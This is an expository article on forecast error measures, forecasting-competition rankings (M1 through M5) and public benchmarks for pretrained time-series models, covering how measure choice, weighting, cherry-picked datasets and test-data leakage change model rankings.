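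The mean MASE correctly penalized the naive forecast's failures, but it still led to a poor choice. When Khaled and El-Kotory added a forecast of zero for every period, it had the lowest MASE at all four lengths. Each range in the table covers the four lengths.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its deciles | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 |
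| Mean of the history | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Naive | 0.93–1.07 | 0.88–0.94 |

TimesFM-3 predicts nine deciles, which divide the possible outcomes into ten equally probable ranges, and normally uses the median as its forecast. Here the median is close to zero, which scores well on MASE but would leave a firm short of stock. Using the mean of the deciles instead removes almost all of this downward bias. It also raises MASE and lowers RMSSE, the squared version of the measure, to about the levels of the simple average of past demand. Both rows use the same predictions and differ only in the number chosen as the forecast.

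### The worst case

Khaled and El-Kotory also summarized the methods by their worst relative performance. They divided each method's mean MASE in each scenario by the lowest mean MASE in that scenario, then took the method's largest ratio across scenarios. Besides AutoARIMA, the classical methods include AutoETS, which also chooses a statistical model automatically, and Theta, a simple method that extrapolates trends. The combination averages the forecasts of these three.

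| Method | Scenarios won | Median ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 10 | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Combination | 2 | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| AutoETS | 2 | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Theta | 2 | 1.25 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 1.20 | 5.65 |

AutoARIMA's typical result is almost as good as TimesFM-3's, but its worst result is much further behind the best method. The seasonal naive forecast won more scenarios than the combination, but its worst result was the worst of any method. A firm that forecasts thousands of products without checking each one may care more about these worst results, shown in the last column, than about the number of wins.

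The worst ratio also changes less than the count of wins when similar methods are added to the comparison. Khaled and El-Kotory later compared 15 methods, including a second version of TimesFM-3 with slightly different settings. The original version's wins fell from 16 to 0, but its worst ratio stayed at 1.31.

However, the worst ratio still depends on which method is best in each scenario. In a variation of the experiment, AutoARIMA had a MASE of 2.30 in its worst scenario, about 2.1 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, which was the best method there. When the classical methods had to detect the season themselves, AutoARIMA's MASE did not change, but the seasonal naive forecast became much worse. TimesFM-3 was now the best method in that scenario, so AutoARIMA's ratio fell to about 1.6. Dividing by a fixed baseline would prevent such changes, provided the baseline's forecasts stay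 the same.

A worst case comes from a single scenario, so it can also result from a software fault. On one seasonal process, AutoETS had a MASE of 2.41 in the Python program that Khaled and El-Kotory used, but 1.04 in an R program. They traced the difference to the Python program, which had failed to find good settings for the model.

### How common such series are

Winning 16 of 36 scenarios means little unless the scenarios resemble the series a user has to forecast. The experiment gives each process and length equal weight, but a real collection may contain many seasonal series and no intermittent ones.

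Khaled and El-Kotory compared their simulated series with 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 competition on four features, including the strength of the trend and of the seasonal pattern. They counted a real series as covered if a simulated one was about as close to it as real series usually are to one another. The original simulations covered 48.5% of the real series, and a version with randomly varied parameters covered 75.8%. Only 1.5% of the real series were closest to the intermittent process, because the M4 data have no intermittent series and so can't be used to confirm the results on intermittent demand.

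Results on simulated series did not predict relative accuracy on real series well, even when the series were closely matched. For each real series, Khaled and El-Kotory used the ten most similar simulated series to predict the ratio of TimesFM-3's MASE to AutoARIMA's. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual ratios and were no better than predicting the same ratio for every series.

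## Results from forecasting competitions

In a forecasting competition, many teams forecast the same real series, and the organizers compare the forecasts with values they held back. The best known are the M-competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. Researchers can rescore the same forecasts with other measures to see how much the ranking of the methods changes.

| Competition | Series | Main scores |
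|---|---|---|
| M-competition (1982) | 1,001 | Mean and median percentage error, mean squared error, average rank, wins over a benchmark |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | Mean and median sMAPE, median relative error, average rank, wins over a benchmark |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | Average of relative sMAPE and relative MASE |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840, including totals | Weighted RMSSE |

### The M-competition

*The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the results of the first competition for 24 methods, some of which forecast only 111 of the series. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) collected comments on these results from seven outside experts. One of them, Everette Gardner, found that the best method depended on the measure. A Bayesian method had the lowest mean squared error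 (MSE) but was mediocre by every other measure. Lewandowski's method had the best median percentage error on the 111 series and the second-best MSE.

Whether combining forecasts improved accuracy also depended on the measure. Makridakis recommended a combination of six simple methods over any one of them. The combination beat its components by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and average rank, but not by median absolute percentage error or MSE. Gardner found the MSE result surprising, because combining forecasts should prevent large errors. He traced it to two of the six components, whose squared errors were large enough to make the combination worse than the other four.

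Gardner gave the MSE a lot of weight because large errors can be disastrous. A factory can't expand its plant in a few weeks, so it loses customers if demand is far above the forecast. That is a good reason to care about large errors, but a few large series dominated the MSE in the M-competition, so the Bayesian method may simply have done well on those.

In other comparisons, every measure favored the same method. Gardner compared exponential smoothing with a fixed parameter against a version that adjusts its parameter over time. On the 111 series, the fixed version did better in all 14 one-step-ahead comparisons by average rank and median percentage error. It also had the lower MSE overall.

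Armstrong and Collopy measured the agreement more systematically, using annual series from the same competition and forecasts one year ahead. They ranked 11 methods by six measures and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.34 on 18 series and 0.68 on 90. They concluded that the measures mostly capture the same thing, and that chance accounts for much of the disagreement in small samples.

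But the increase was much smaller for one of the six measures, the count of wins over the naive forecast. The average correlation among the other five rose from 0.36 to 0.80, while their average correlation with the win count rose only from 0.30 to 0.43. Noise probably doesn't explain this, because the win count was the most consistent of the six from one sample to the next. Armstrong and Collopy calculated that the root mean squared error would need 170 series to rank the methods as reliably as the win count did with 18. The win count probably differs from the others because it ignores the size of the errors.

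### Scoring the M3-competition again

The M3-competition used three times as many series as the first M-competition, and the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* describes its conclusions as similar to those of the earlier contests. Hyndman and Koehler later introduced the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* and used it to compare four of the M3 methods at each horizon.

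The M3 forecasts are public. The results below come from rescoring seven of the entries, using a seasonal lag for MASE. Each entry's place is in brackets. All except Theta come from commercial forecasting programs.

| Entry | sMAPE | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76% (1) | 17.42% (2) | 1.39 (1) |
| ForecastPro | 13.06% (2) | 18.00% (3) | 1.47 (3) |
| ForecastX | 13.09% (3) | 17.35% (1) | 1.42 (2) |
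| Automatic Box–Jenkins | 13.72% (4) | 19.13% (5) | 1.54 (5) |
| Autobox 2 | 13.82% (5) | 18.23% (4) | 1.51 (4) |
| Autobox 1 | 15.20% (6) | 20.36% (7) | 1.69 (7) |
| Autobox 3 | 15.46% (7) | 19.31% (6) | 1.57 (6) |

Ranking the methods by MASE instead of sMAPE swaps three pairs of neighbors and moves no method by more than one place, so the correlation between the two rankings is 0.89. Some of the swaps are more than near-ties. For example, Autobox 1 is about 2% better than Autobox 3 by sMAPE but 8% worse by MASE, so the choice between them depends on the measure.

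Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, tested the competition's conclusions for statistical significance, which the organizers had not done. They compared each method with the best one and with the average, and found that some methods were significantly better than others. They also found a significant relationship among the accuracy measures. However, they did not consider it proven that a combination of methods was better than the individual methods in it.

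Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, disputed how Koning and colleagues treated combinations and measures. The combination's error was 4.7% lower than its typical component's, which is the relevant comparison for a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which component will do best. Koning and colleagues had tested whether the combination beat all of its components, which is much harder, so both results can be true.

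Armstrong worried that readers would take "significant agreement" between accuracy measures to mean that the choice of measure makes little difference. His concern is justified, because a significant correlation only shows that two rankings are related. With 20 methods, a correlation of about 0.45 is significant, and two rankings correlated at that level can still have different methods in first place. His own evidence that the choice matters is less convincing for the M3-competition, since it comes mainly from his 1992 study with Collopy, where the disagreement was greatest on 18 series.

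### The two halves of the M4 score

The organizers of the M4-competition combined sMAPE and MASE into one score, the overall weighted average (OWA):

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_b} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_b}\right)$$

The baseline $b$ is a naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) explain in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings* that the organizers averaged each measure over all 100,000 series before dividing by the baseline's average. An OWA of 0.9 therefore means that a method's two averages are below the baseline's by a mean of 10%.

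Dividing the averages once, rather than dividing the errors on each series, avoids extreme ratios. But if one method has the better sMAPE and another the better MASE, the choice of baseline can still change which ranks higher. This is because the baseline's two averages determine how much a point of sMAPE counts relative to a point of MASE.

Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won the M4 competition with a hybrid of statistical and machine learning methods. The hybrid's sMAPE was close to 10% better than that of the organizers' combination benchmark, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*. The order below first place was less clear. The organizers put the correlation between sMAPE and MASE at about 0.90, and used both because methods could still rank differently on each.

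Egrioglu and Fildes scored the ten best entries in several other ways. For example, they calculated the OWA from the median sMAPE and MASE instead of the means, and they counted the series on which each entry had the lowest sMAPE of the ten.

| Entry | Official place | Place by mean sMAPE | Place by OWA from medians | Series on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 1 | 1 | 2 | 18.5% |
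| Montero-Manso and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11.0% |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 3 | 5 | 3 | 8.7% |
| Jaganathan and Prakash | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7.4% |
| Fiorucci and Louzada | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6.8% |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.9% |
| Shaub | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7.4% |
| Legaki and Koutsouri | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8.6% |
| Doornik and colleagues | 9 | 7 | 9 | 10.4% |
| Pedregal and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 8 | 14.2% |

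Summarising errors by medians instead of means changes the winner, but it doesn't change the rankings as dramatically as Egrioglu and Fildes conclude. Montero-Manso and colleagues come first with an OWA of 0.8037 from medians, against 0.8048 for Smyl, a difference of about 0.1%. The official places and the places by medians have a correlation above 0.9. Agreement was weaker for sMAPE alone on some kinds of data. The correlation between its mean and median rankings was 0.92 on quarterly series but 0.44 on weekly ones. Egrioglu and Fildes also conclude that the mean is unsuitable because the errors are so skewed, but skewness isn't a sufficient reason to reject it, since a user harmed by large errors will want them to count.

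The last column of the table, by contrast, has a correlation of only about 0.1 with the official order, and the entry in tenth place was best on more series than any other except Smyl's. Eight of the ten entries were combinations of methods, so many of their forecasts were probably similar. Similar entries split the first places among themselves, while an entry that differs from the rest may often be either the best or the worst. The average rank is less vulnerable to this because it uses an entry's rank on every series, not only those where it came first.

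A significance test would not help much in choosing among these orders. With 100,000 series, the critical difference in average rank between ten methods is only about 0.04 places, so a rank test can find a significant difference between methods that are almost equally good.

### Whether one forecast can serve two measures

*Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, repeats Kolassa's objection to judging one forecast by several measures, as the OWA does. An M4 entrant could submit only one number for each future value, and the best number for MASE isn't always the best for sMAPE.

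Suppose a product's monthly sales are 1, 10 or 20, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the median) | 6.7 | 75.8% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 74.3% |

The best forecast is 10 under MASE and 20 under sMAPE. The OWA is a compromise between the two, and the best forecast under it depends on the baseline's scores, which are unrelated to how the firm will use the forecast.

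The conflict was probably small for most M4 series. sMAPE depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual value, and it gives the same error to a forecast of twice the actual value as to a forecast of half of it. So if the logarithms of the possible values have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the median is the best forecast under both measures. Many positive economic series come close to that, which may be one reason the sMAPE and MASE rankings agreed so well. A measure whose best forecast is the mean, such as RMSSE, would conflict with MASE more often.

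### Products, stores and totals in the M5

The M5 competition used 30,490 daily sales series, each for one product in one store, and many had zero sales on most days. As *On Forecast Stability* (2023) explains, the organizers replaced MASE with a version of the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) because MASE would have favored forecasts of zero.

The entrants also had to forecast totals, such as the sales of each store or of the whole company. Together with the individual products, these formed 12 levels and 42,840 series. The official score was a weighted sum of the RMSSEs:

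$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{RMSSE}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{12}\times\frac{\text{dollar sales of series } i}{\text{total dollar sales}}$$

The dollar sales cover the last 28 days of the training data. Each level has a weight of one twelfth, so the single series of total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product series together.

*A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* tested how stable the resulting ranking is. It split the product series at random into two halves 76 times, each time recalculating the totals in each half, ranking the top 50 entries on both, and correlating the rankings. It also compared the rankings for the first and last 14 days of the test period, both over all levels and for the individual products alone. For this table, MASE, RMSSE and sMAPE weight each level equally but ignore prices.

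| Measure | Two halves of the products | Two halves of the test period | The same, individual products only | Agreement with the official ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| RMSSE | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| sMAPE | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Official score | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.74 | 1 |

By the official M5 score, an entry's rank in the first two weeks did not predict its rank in the next two. Among the top five entries, the correlation between results on two halves of the products was only 0.29, even with more than 15,000 products in each half. The top 50 entries are all fairly good, so correlations among them are lower than they would be across the whole field. Even so, there is little reason to trust the exact order of the top entries.

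The totals caused most of the instability, so a competition with tens of thousands of series can still depend mainly on a few. When the study weighted all 42,840 series equally, the correlation between the two halves of the products rose to 0.99 for MASE, RMSSE and sMAPE, because the few series at the upper levels then had almost no influence. The official score was also fairly stable on the individual products alone.

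The last 14 days are also further ahead, which complicates the comparison across time because some methods may be better at short horizons. But that would affect the individual products too, and their rankings changed much less. What happened to total sales in those four weeks probably matters more.

In the M5, weighting the series by price changed the rankings much more than the choice between absolute and squared errors did. The rankings by MASE and RMSSE had a correlation of 0.94 without price weights and 0.93 with them. The rankings by RMSSE with and without price weights had a correlation of 0.73. According to the study, correlations involving unstable measures are themselves unreliable, but the difference here is large.

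Results for totals and individual series also differed in the marketplace data of Islam and Mohammed. Nineteen methods were significantly better than the marketplace's own method at forecasting for individual customers, but none was significantly better at forecasting total spending.

An organizer who cares about totals can still get more stable rankings than those of the M5. In a version with only the total and the individual products, giving the total a weight of 5% barely reduced the stability of the top 50, even though the total still counted 1,500 times as much as an average product. A price-weighted mean absolute error was also more stable across products than the official score (0.66 against 0.56), and it has the advantage of measuring errors in dollars.

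Stability alone isn't enough to recommend a measure. For individual products, sMAPE gave the most stable ranking in the experiment, almost identical on the two halves of the data. But multiplying an entry's forecasts by a constant gave the lowest sMAPE when that constant was zero. This was true of every entry, so all the entrants would have scored better by forecasting no sales at all.

### Forecasts made for a known score

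The entrants in the M4 and M5 competitions knew how the organizers would score them and could adjust their forecasts to suit. In the M5, the teams in second and fifth place multiplied their forecasts by a constant, which other participants called a "magic number". To test how much such constants can matter, the M5 study gave every entry the multiplier that would have worked best in the test period. No entrant could have known those values, so the experiment shows the largest possible effect. By the official measure, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one for individual products, but only 0.62 for total sales.

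Scoring old forecasts with a new measure has limited value because entrants prepared them with the original measure in mind. MASE and RMSSE agreed closely in the M5, but this doesn't prove that the choice between them is harmless on intermittent data. The entrants were aiming for a low RMSSE, so they had no reason to submit zeros. If the organizers had announced MASE instead, some teams would probably have lowered their forecasts for slow-selling products.

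A comparison is also unfair when the error measure suits only some of the methods. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that compare methods by mean absolute error after training the new method to minimize absolute errors and its rivals to minimize squared errors. A ranking of M5 entries by MASE could likewise favor teams whose forecasts happened to lie closer to the median.

Some researchers doubt that such mismatches matter much. *Forecasting and loss functions* argued that a single forecast has so many uses that nobody could match the fitting method to all of them, and found little evidence that matching would change how methods compare. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022), by Koutsandreas and colleagues, used average ranks in a large empirical comparison of error measures. It found only small discrepancies between them, and the smallest were between measures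 of the same type (percentage, relative or scaled).

That result fits the M3 and M4, where switching between sMAPE and MASE mostly changed the order of methods that were already close. It applies less to the M5, where the totals and the price weights changed the order more than the error measure did. For many individual products in the M5, a forecast of zero may also have minimized absolute error.

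## Public benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model is a neural network that learns from a huge collection of series and can then forecast new ones without further training. Developers claim that such models work on almost any kind of series. Supporting such a broad claim requires more than a few datasets, so they report results on public benchmarks with dozens of them. Most of these benchmarks now use both the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and some form of ranking.

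### From a single forecast to an overall score

A benchmark is a set of tasks, each of which is one dataset with a fixed horizon. In fev-bench and in TIME, a benchmark by Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), the calculation has four steps:

1. Forecast every test period of every series, and divide the mean absolute error by the scale of the series to get the MASE.
2. Take the arithmetic mean of these values over all the series and test periods in the task.
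3. Divide it by the seasonal naive forecast's mean MASE on the same task.
4. Take the geometric mean of these ratios over all the tasks. Separately, rank the models on each task and average the ranks, or calculate win rates.

The skill score in fev-bench is one minus this geometric mean, after clipping extreme ratios.

| Benchmark | Size | Point score for each task | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
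| Monash archive | 42 datasets | Mean MASE, among others | Left to the user |
| GIFT-Eval | 97 tasks | At first MAPE, later MASE, relative to seasonal naive | Average rank, geometric mean |
| BOOM | Many series from computer monitoring | MASE relative to a naive forecast | Shifted geometric mean, average rank |
| fev-bench | 100 tasks | MASE relative to seasonal naive | Skill score, win rate |
| TIME | 98 tasks | MASE relative to seasonal naive | Geometric mean, average rank |

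The Monash archive is a collection of datasets without evaluation software. Shchur and colleagues point out that two researchers can use the same dataset from such a collection but choose different horizons, test periods and ways of averaging, so their results may not be comparable. The later benchmarks specify these choices.

Because every task counts equally, a series in a large dataset has very little influence. The 48,000 monthly series from the M4 competition make up a third of the series in GIFT-Eval but only one of its 97 tasks.

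Within a task, series with very small scales can still dominate the mean MASE. idevede's *ADD tempo ensemble*, a proposed change to the files behind GIFT-Eval's leaderboard, includes the existing results for FlowState, a pretrained model from IBM. On daily COVID-19 deaths, FlowState's absolute errors added up to 5% of the actual total, but its mean MASE was 34.6, probably mostly because of a few series that had barely changed in training. In a plain average over the 97 tasks, this task would add 0.36 to FlowState's MASE. Dividing by the baseline and taking a geometric mean limits the task's effect on the overall score, but the same few series still determine the task's result.

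BOOM scores nearly constant series separately. Shchur and colleagues checked that no series in fev-bench has a scale close to zero. For TIME, Qiao and colleagues screen for nearly constant series before testing. Their software flags a variable if its five most common values make up at least half of its observations, and human reviewers decide whether to keep it. Any series that is zero at least half the time meets this condition, so TIME probably contains few of the intermittent series on which a forecast of zero scores well on MASE.

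### Ranks and errors on GIFT-Eval

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) originally scored point forecasts by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to compare the whole range of outcomes a model predicts with what happened. Lower values are better for both scores. The paper divided both by those of the seasonal naive forecast, then averaged each model's ranks on CRPS so that no single dataset would skew the comparison.

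The leaderboard later switched to MASE. At the time of idevede's proposal, the leaderboard's code listed models with no reported test data leakage first, then sorted by average rank on MASE. FlowState's results show one advantage of the switch. On taxi data recorded every 15 minutes, its average error was more than a trillion times the actual value, but its MASE for the same forecasts was 0.55. The first figure is presumably so large because some actual values were almost zero.

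In the original results, the model with the lowest average error often did not have the best average rank. On the 15 transport tasks, Moirai-Base, a pretrained model from Salesforce, had the lowest CRPS, at 0.478 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, and an average rank of 6.13. TFT, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, had a relative CRPS of 0.485 but the best average rank, 4.80.

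The four sales tasks show how ranks can exaggerate small differences. TFT had the lowest CRPS, at 0.364, and Google's TimesFM had 0.365, but TFT's average rank was 8.00 and TimesFM's was 2.75. Several other models had a CRPS between 0.365 and 0.386, so a tiny change in error could move a model several places.

### Win rates and skill scores on fev-bench

Shchur and colleagues built fev-bench from 96 datasets. They test small datasets over up to 20 periods and the largest over one, because a result based on a few series needs more test periods to be reliable. Besides MASE, they use a scaled quantile loss, which scores nine predicted quantiles and divides the loss by the same scale as MASE.

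| Model | Win rate, MASE | Skill score, MASE | Win rate, quantile loss | Skill score, quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 88.1% | 35.5% | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 76.9% | 30.0% | 82.7% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 75.1% | 30.2% | 77.6% | 42.2% |
| Toto-1.0 | 66.9% | 28.2% | 70.2% | 40.7% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 61.2% | 27.3% | 64.4% | 39.3% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 60.8% | 26.5% | 64.4% | 38.9% |
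| TabPFN-TS | 58.7% | 27.6% | 63.0% | 39.6% |
| Sundial | 53.4% | 24.7% | 46.0% | 33.4% |
| Statistical ensemble | 48.5% | 15.7% | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| AutoARIMA | 36.7% | 11.2% | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| AutoTheta | 34.9% | 11.0% | 27.1% | 5.5% |
| AutoETS | 33.2% | 2.3% | 33.7% | −26.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 21.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Naive | 19.3% | −16.7% | 13.8% | −45.4% |
| Drift | 15.4% | −18.1% | 9.3% | −45.8% |

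On MASE, the win rate and the skill score rank the 15 models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 swap places, and TabPFN-TS is seventh by win rate but fifth by skill score. The two measures differ more in the size of the gaps between models. For example, the naive forecast's win rate is only 1.7 points below the seasonal naive forecast's, but its errors are 17% larger on average.

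Win rate and skill score conflict more seriously under the quantile loss. AutoETS has a better win rate than AutoTheta (33.7% against 27.1%) but a worse skill score (−26.8% against 5.5%). AutoETS also wins more comparisons than the seasonal naive forecast does, even though its average error is 27% larger.

A few very bad results could explain this. If AutoETS matched AutoTheta's average on 94 tasks and had 100 times the baseline's error on the other six, its skill score would be about −25%. Its MASE is better than the baseline's, so the problem is probably the range of outcomes it predicts, not its central forecast. AutoETS has a similar pattern on BOOM, where its CRPS is almost twice that of the naive forecast but its average rank is better, at 10.96 against 11.78.

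AutoETS is a reasonable choice over the seasonal naive forecast for a user who needs only the central forecast. It is riskier for setting safety stocks from the predicted range, because it may fail badly on a few tasks and the win rate does not reveal those failures.

Resampling the tasks shows that Chronos-2 is significantly ahead of every other model on the quantile loss, but the results for TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlap so much that either could be second on a slightly different set of tasks.

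In 42 tasks, the data include related variables that change over time, such as promotions or weather, and only Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS can use them. This helps a retailer who has such data, but Chronos-2's overall lead overstates how much better it is likely to be for someone who has only past sales.

Failed runs also affect the scores. The statistical ensemble exceeded the six-hour limit on 11 tasks, so it was assigned the seasonal naive forecast's error on those tasks. Its skill score on MASE is 15.7% over all 100 tasks, but about 17.5% over the 89 it completed. The penalty is fair for a user who needs a forecast on time, but it makes the score a mix of speed and accuracy.

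### Averaging by task or by variable

Qiao and colleagues published average ranks and geometric means for 12 pretrained models on TIME. They also grouped individual variables, such as one measurement from one sensor, by their features and averaged errors over the variables in each group instead of over tasks. The models' order in these groups differed from their order by task.

The last column below estimates the result for the whole benchmark when averaging by variable, by combining the results for the more complex and less complex halves of the variables. The first and last columns show geometric means of MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast, with places in brackets.

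| Model | By task | Average rank over tasks | By variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.662 (1) | 2.44 | 0.612 (1) |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.669 (2) | 3.15 | 0.627 (2) |
| TiRex | 0.683 (3) | 4.01 | 0.651 (4) |
| Toto | 0.698 (4) | 5.55 | 0.661 (5) |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.703 (5) | 5.78 | 0.649 (3) |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.718 (6) | 6.60 | 0.665 (6) |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.733 (7) | 7.17 | 0.694 (8) |
| Kairos | 0.739 (8) | 7.59 | 0.698 (9) |
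| Sundial | 0.758 (9) | 7.87 | 0.678 (7) |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 0.788 (10) | 9.74 | 0.745 (11) |
| VisionTS++ | 0.805 (11) | 8.83 | 0.738 (10) |
| Moirai | 0.826 (12) | 10.11 | 0.771 (12) |

Replacing the geometric mean with the average rank only swaps the positions of TimesFM 1.0 and VisionTS++. Averaging by variable changes more positions, moving Moirai 2.0 from fifth to third and Sundial from ninth to seventh, but the top two models stay the same. On this benchmark, the choice of unit affects the order more than the choice between ranks and errors.

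Three datasets of activity on Microsoft's Azure cloud supply about 70% of TIME's 6,625 variables but only 3 of its 98 tasks. Averaging by variable therefore mostly measures how well a model forecasts cloud activity. Averaging by task has a different bias, because 39 tasks come from a single program that monitors the sea around Australia. TIME gets this many tasks from the program by using its data at several frequencies and horizons.

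Qiao and colleagues do not settle which level of averaging is best, and neither represents forecasting in general. A cloud company could reasonably prefer the average by variable, while someone with a varied collection of datasets might weight each source equally.

### Choosing the datasets

Before large benchmarks became common, researchers usually tested a new method on three to six datasets they chose themselves. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much this choice can matter. They ranked 13 methods by symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) on a set of common datasets, then looked for subsets that favored each method.

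| Datasets selected | Methods that could come first | Methods that could reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| 4 | 6 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| 6 | Not given | 10 of 13 |

With four datasets, a typical number in published papers, almost half of the methods could appear to be the best if the datasets were chosen favorably. The neural networks TCN and Informer benefited most from such a choice. Their ranks on single datasets ranged from first to last, yet Informer could come first on a selection of five datasets and TCN on a selection of six. The neural network NHITS and the classical method ETS had the best median ranks over all the datasets, and ETS was the more consistent of the two.

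These are the most favorable selections for each method, so they show what a researcher could report rather than what researchers usually report. A selection can also mislead when the researcher didn't intend to favor any method. Roque and colleagues found that testing on six datasets instead of three made researchers about 40% less likely to name the wrong method as best. They used only sMAPE, so the exact numbers might differ with MASE.

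A model's rank can depend on which tasks a benchmark includes, though less so in large benchmarks. Shchur and colleagues selected 20 of the 100 tasks in fev-bench as a smaller version meant to represent the whole. TabPFN-TS has the second-best MASE skill score on those 20 tasks (35.1%) but the fifth-best on all 100 (27.6%). By win rate, it ranks fifth on the smaller version and seventh on the full one.

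The people who choose a benchmark's datasets often work for companies that make the models it tests. Salesforce researchers created GIFT-Eval and the Moirai models, Amazon researchers created fev-bench and Chronos-2, and Datadog researchers created BOOM and Toto. Each company's models did well on its own benchmark. A benchmark can favor its creators' models unintentionally, because a team that builds a model for certain kinds of data is likely to test it on similar data. Chronos-2 also came first on TIME, which has two authors from Datadog and none from Amazon, so its success doesn't depend only on Amazon's choice of tasks.

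### Test data that models have already seen

A benchmark is meant to measure how well a pretrained model forecasts series that weren't in its training data. If the developers trained the model on the test data, which researchers call leakage, it may have learned the values it is supposed to forecast. Training on only the earlier part of a benchmark series is a milder problem because it excludes those values, but the series is still no longer new to the model.

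In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (August 2026), Hyndman warned that leakage was making public leaderboards increasingly unreliable. He cited *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), by Meyer and colleagues, which examined 401 datasets used across 22 pretrained models. Only about 24 of the datasets (6%) had not been used to train any of the models.

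Anyone who wants to compare all 22 models on data that none of them has trained on therefore has very few existing datasets to choose from. A dataset counts as used if even one of the models trained on it, so any given model may not have trained on all of the other 94%.

Leakage can affect geometric means and win rates by different amounts. Suppose a model has memorized five of 100 tasks, and its error on those falls from 0.7 to 0.1 times the baseline's. The geometric mean over all 100 tasks drops by about 9%, far more than the gap between the two best models on TIME. If the model won 70% of its comparisons on those five tasks before and now wins all of them, its overall win rate rises by only 1.5 points. But many small improvements from leakage could change the order of closely matched models without changing the geometric mean much.

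Aksu and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the training data of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai partly overlapped with GIFT-Eval. They published a separate collection of about 230 billion data points for training that avoids this overlap, and retrained Moirai on it. The GIFT-Eval leaderboard also labels models with reported leakage.

For fev-bench, developers must declare any task if they trained their model on its dataset at the same frequency. Shchur and colleagues then replace the model's result on that task with the result from Chronos-Bolt, an older model that saw none of the data. They replaced results on 28% of the tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and 8% for Toto-1.0.

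The replacement removes the suspect results but makes the models look more alike. Moirai-2.0's errors are about 1.1% lower than Chronos-Bolt's over all the tasks, but about 1.5% lower on the tasks where Moirai-2.0's results were not replaced. The method also relies on developers to know and report what they trained on.

Newer benchmarks use unfamiliar data instead. For TIME, Qiao and colleagues looked for datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. TIME still includes five hourly electricity price series, each with 52,416 values, that appear to be the same as those in fev-bench. Any public dataset can also end up in the training data of later models.

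*TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2026) introduced 73 new datasets for the same reason. It states that every pretrained model tested on GIFT-Eval except Moirai 2.0 had trained on some of the benchmark's test data. That claim is too broad for the current leaderboard, where several leading models have no reported leakage.

Hyndman points out that new datasets can't rule out indirect leakage. The pandemic affected many series at once, so a model trained on hospital or travel data from 2020 has some information about other series from the same period. The safest test would use values recorded after the developers finished training the model.

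### Standings in 2026

The leading model depends on the benchmark. The most recent results by August 2026 were as follows.

| Benchmark | Date of results | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| fev-bench | February 2026 | Chronos-2, by win rate and skill score |
| TempusBench, single series | April 2026 | TiRex, by win rate |
| TIME | 2026 | Chronos-2, by geometric mean and average rank |
| GIFT-Eval, no reported leakage | By August 2026 | ASTEP |

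*Beyond the leaderboard*, an undated article by Wen, Gifford and colleagues, the team that built ASTEP, reports the GIFT-Eval result. It places ASTEP ahead of the team's other model, PatchTST-FM, which narrowly beat FlowState, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and a version of Chronos-2 trained on synthetic data. The article describes differences on the leaderboard as shrinking to fractions of a percent. With gaps this small, the exact order means little, especially as three new entries reversed the order of three others in September.

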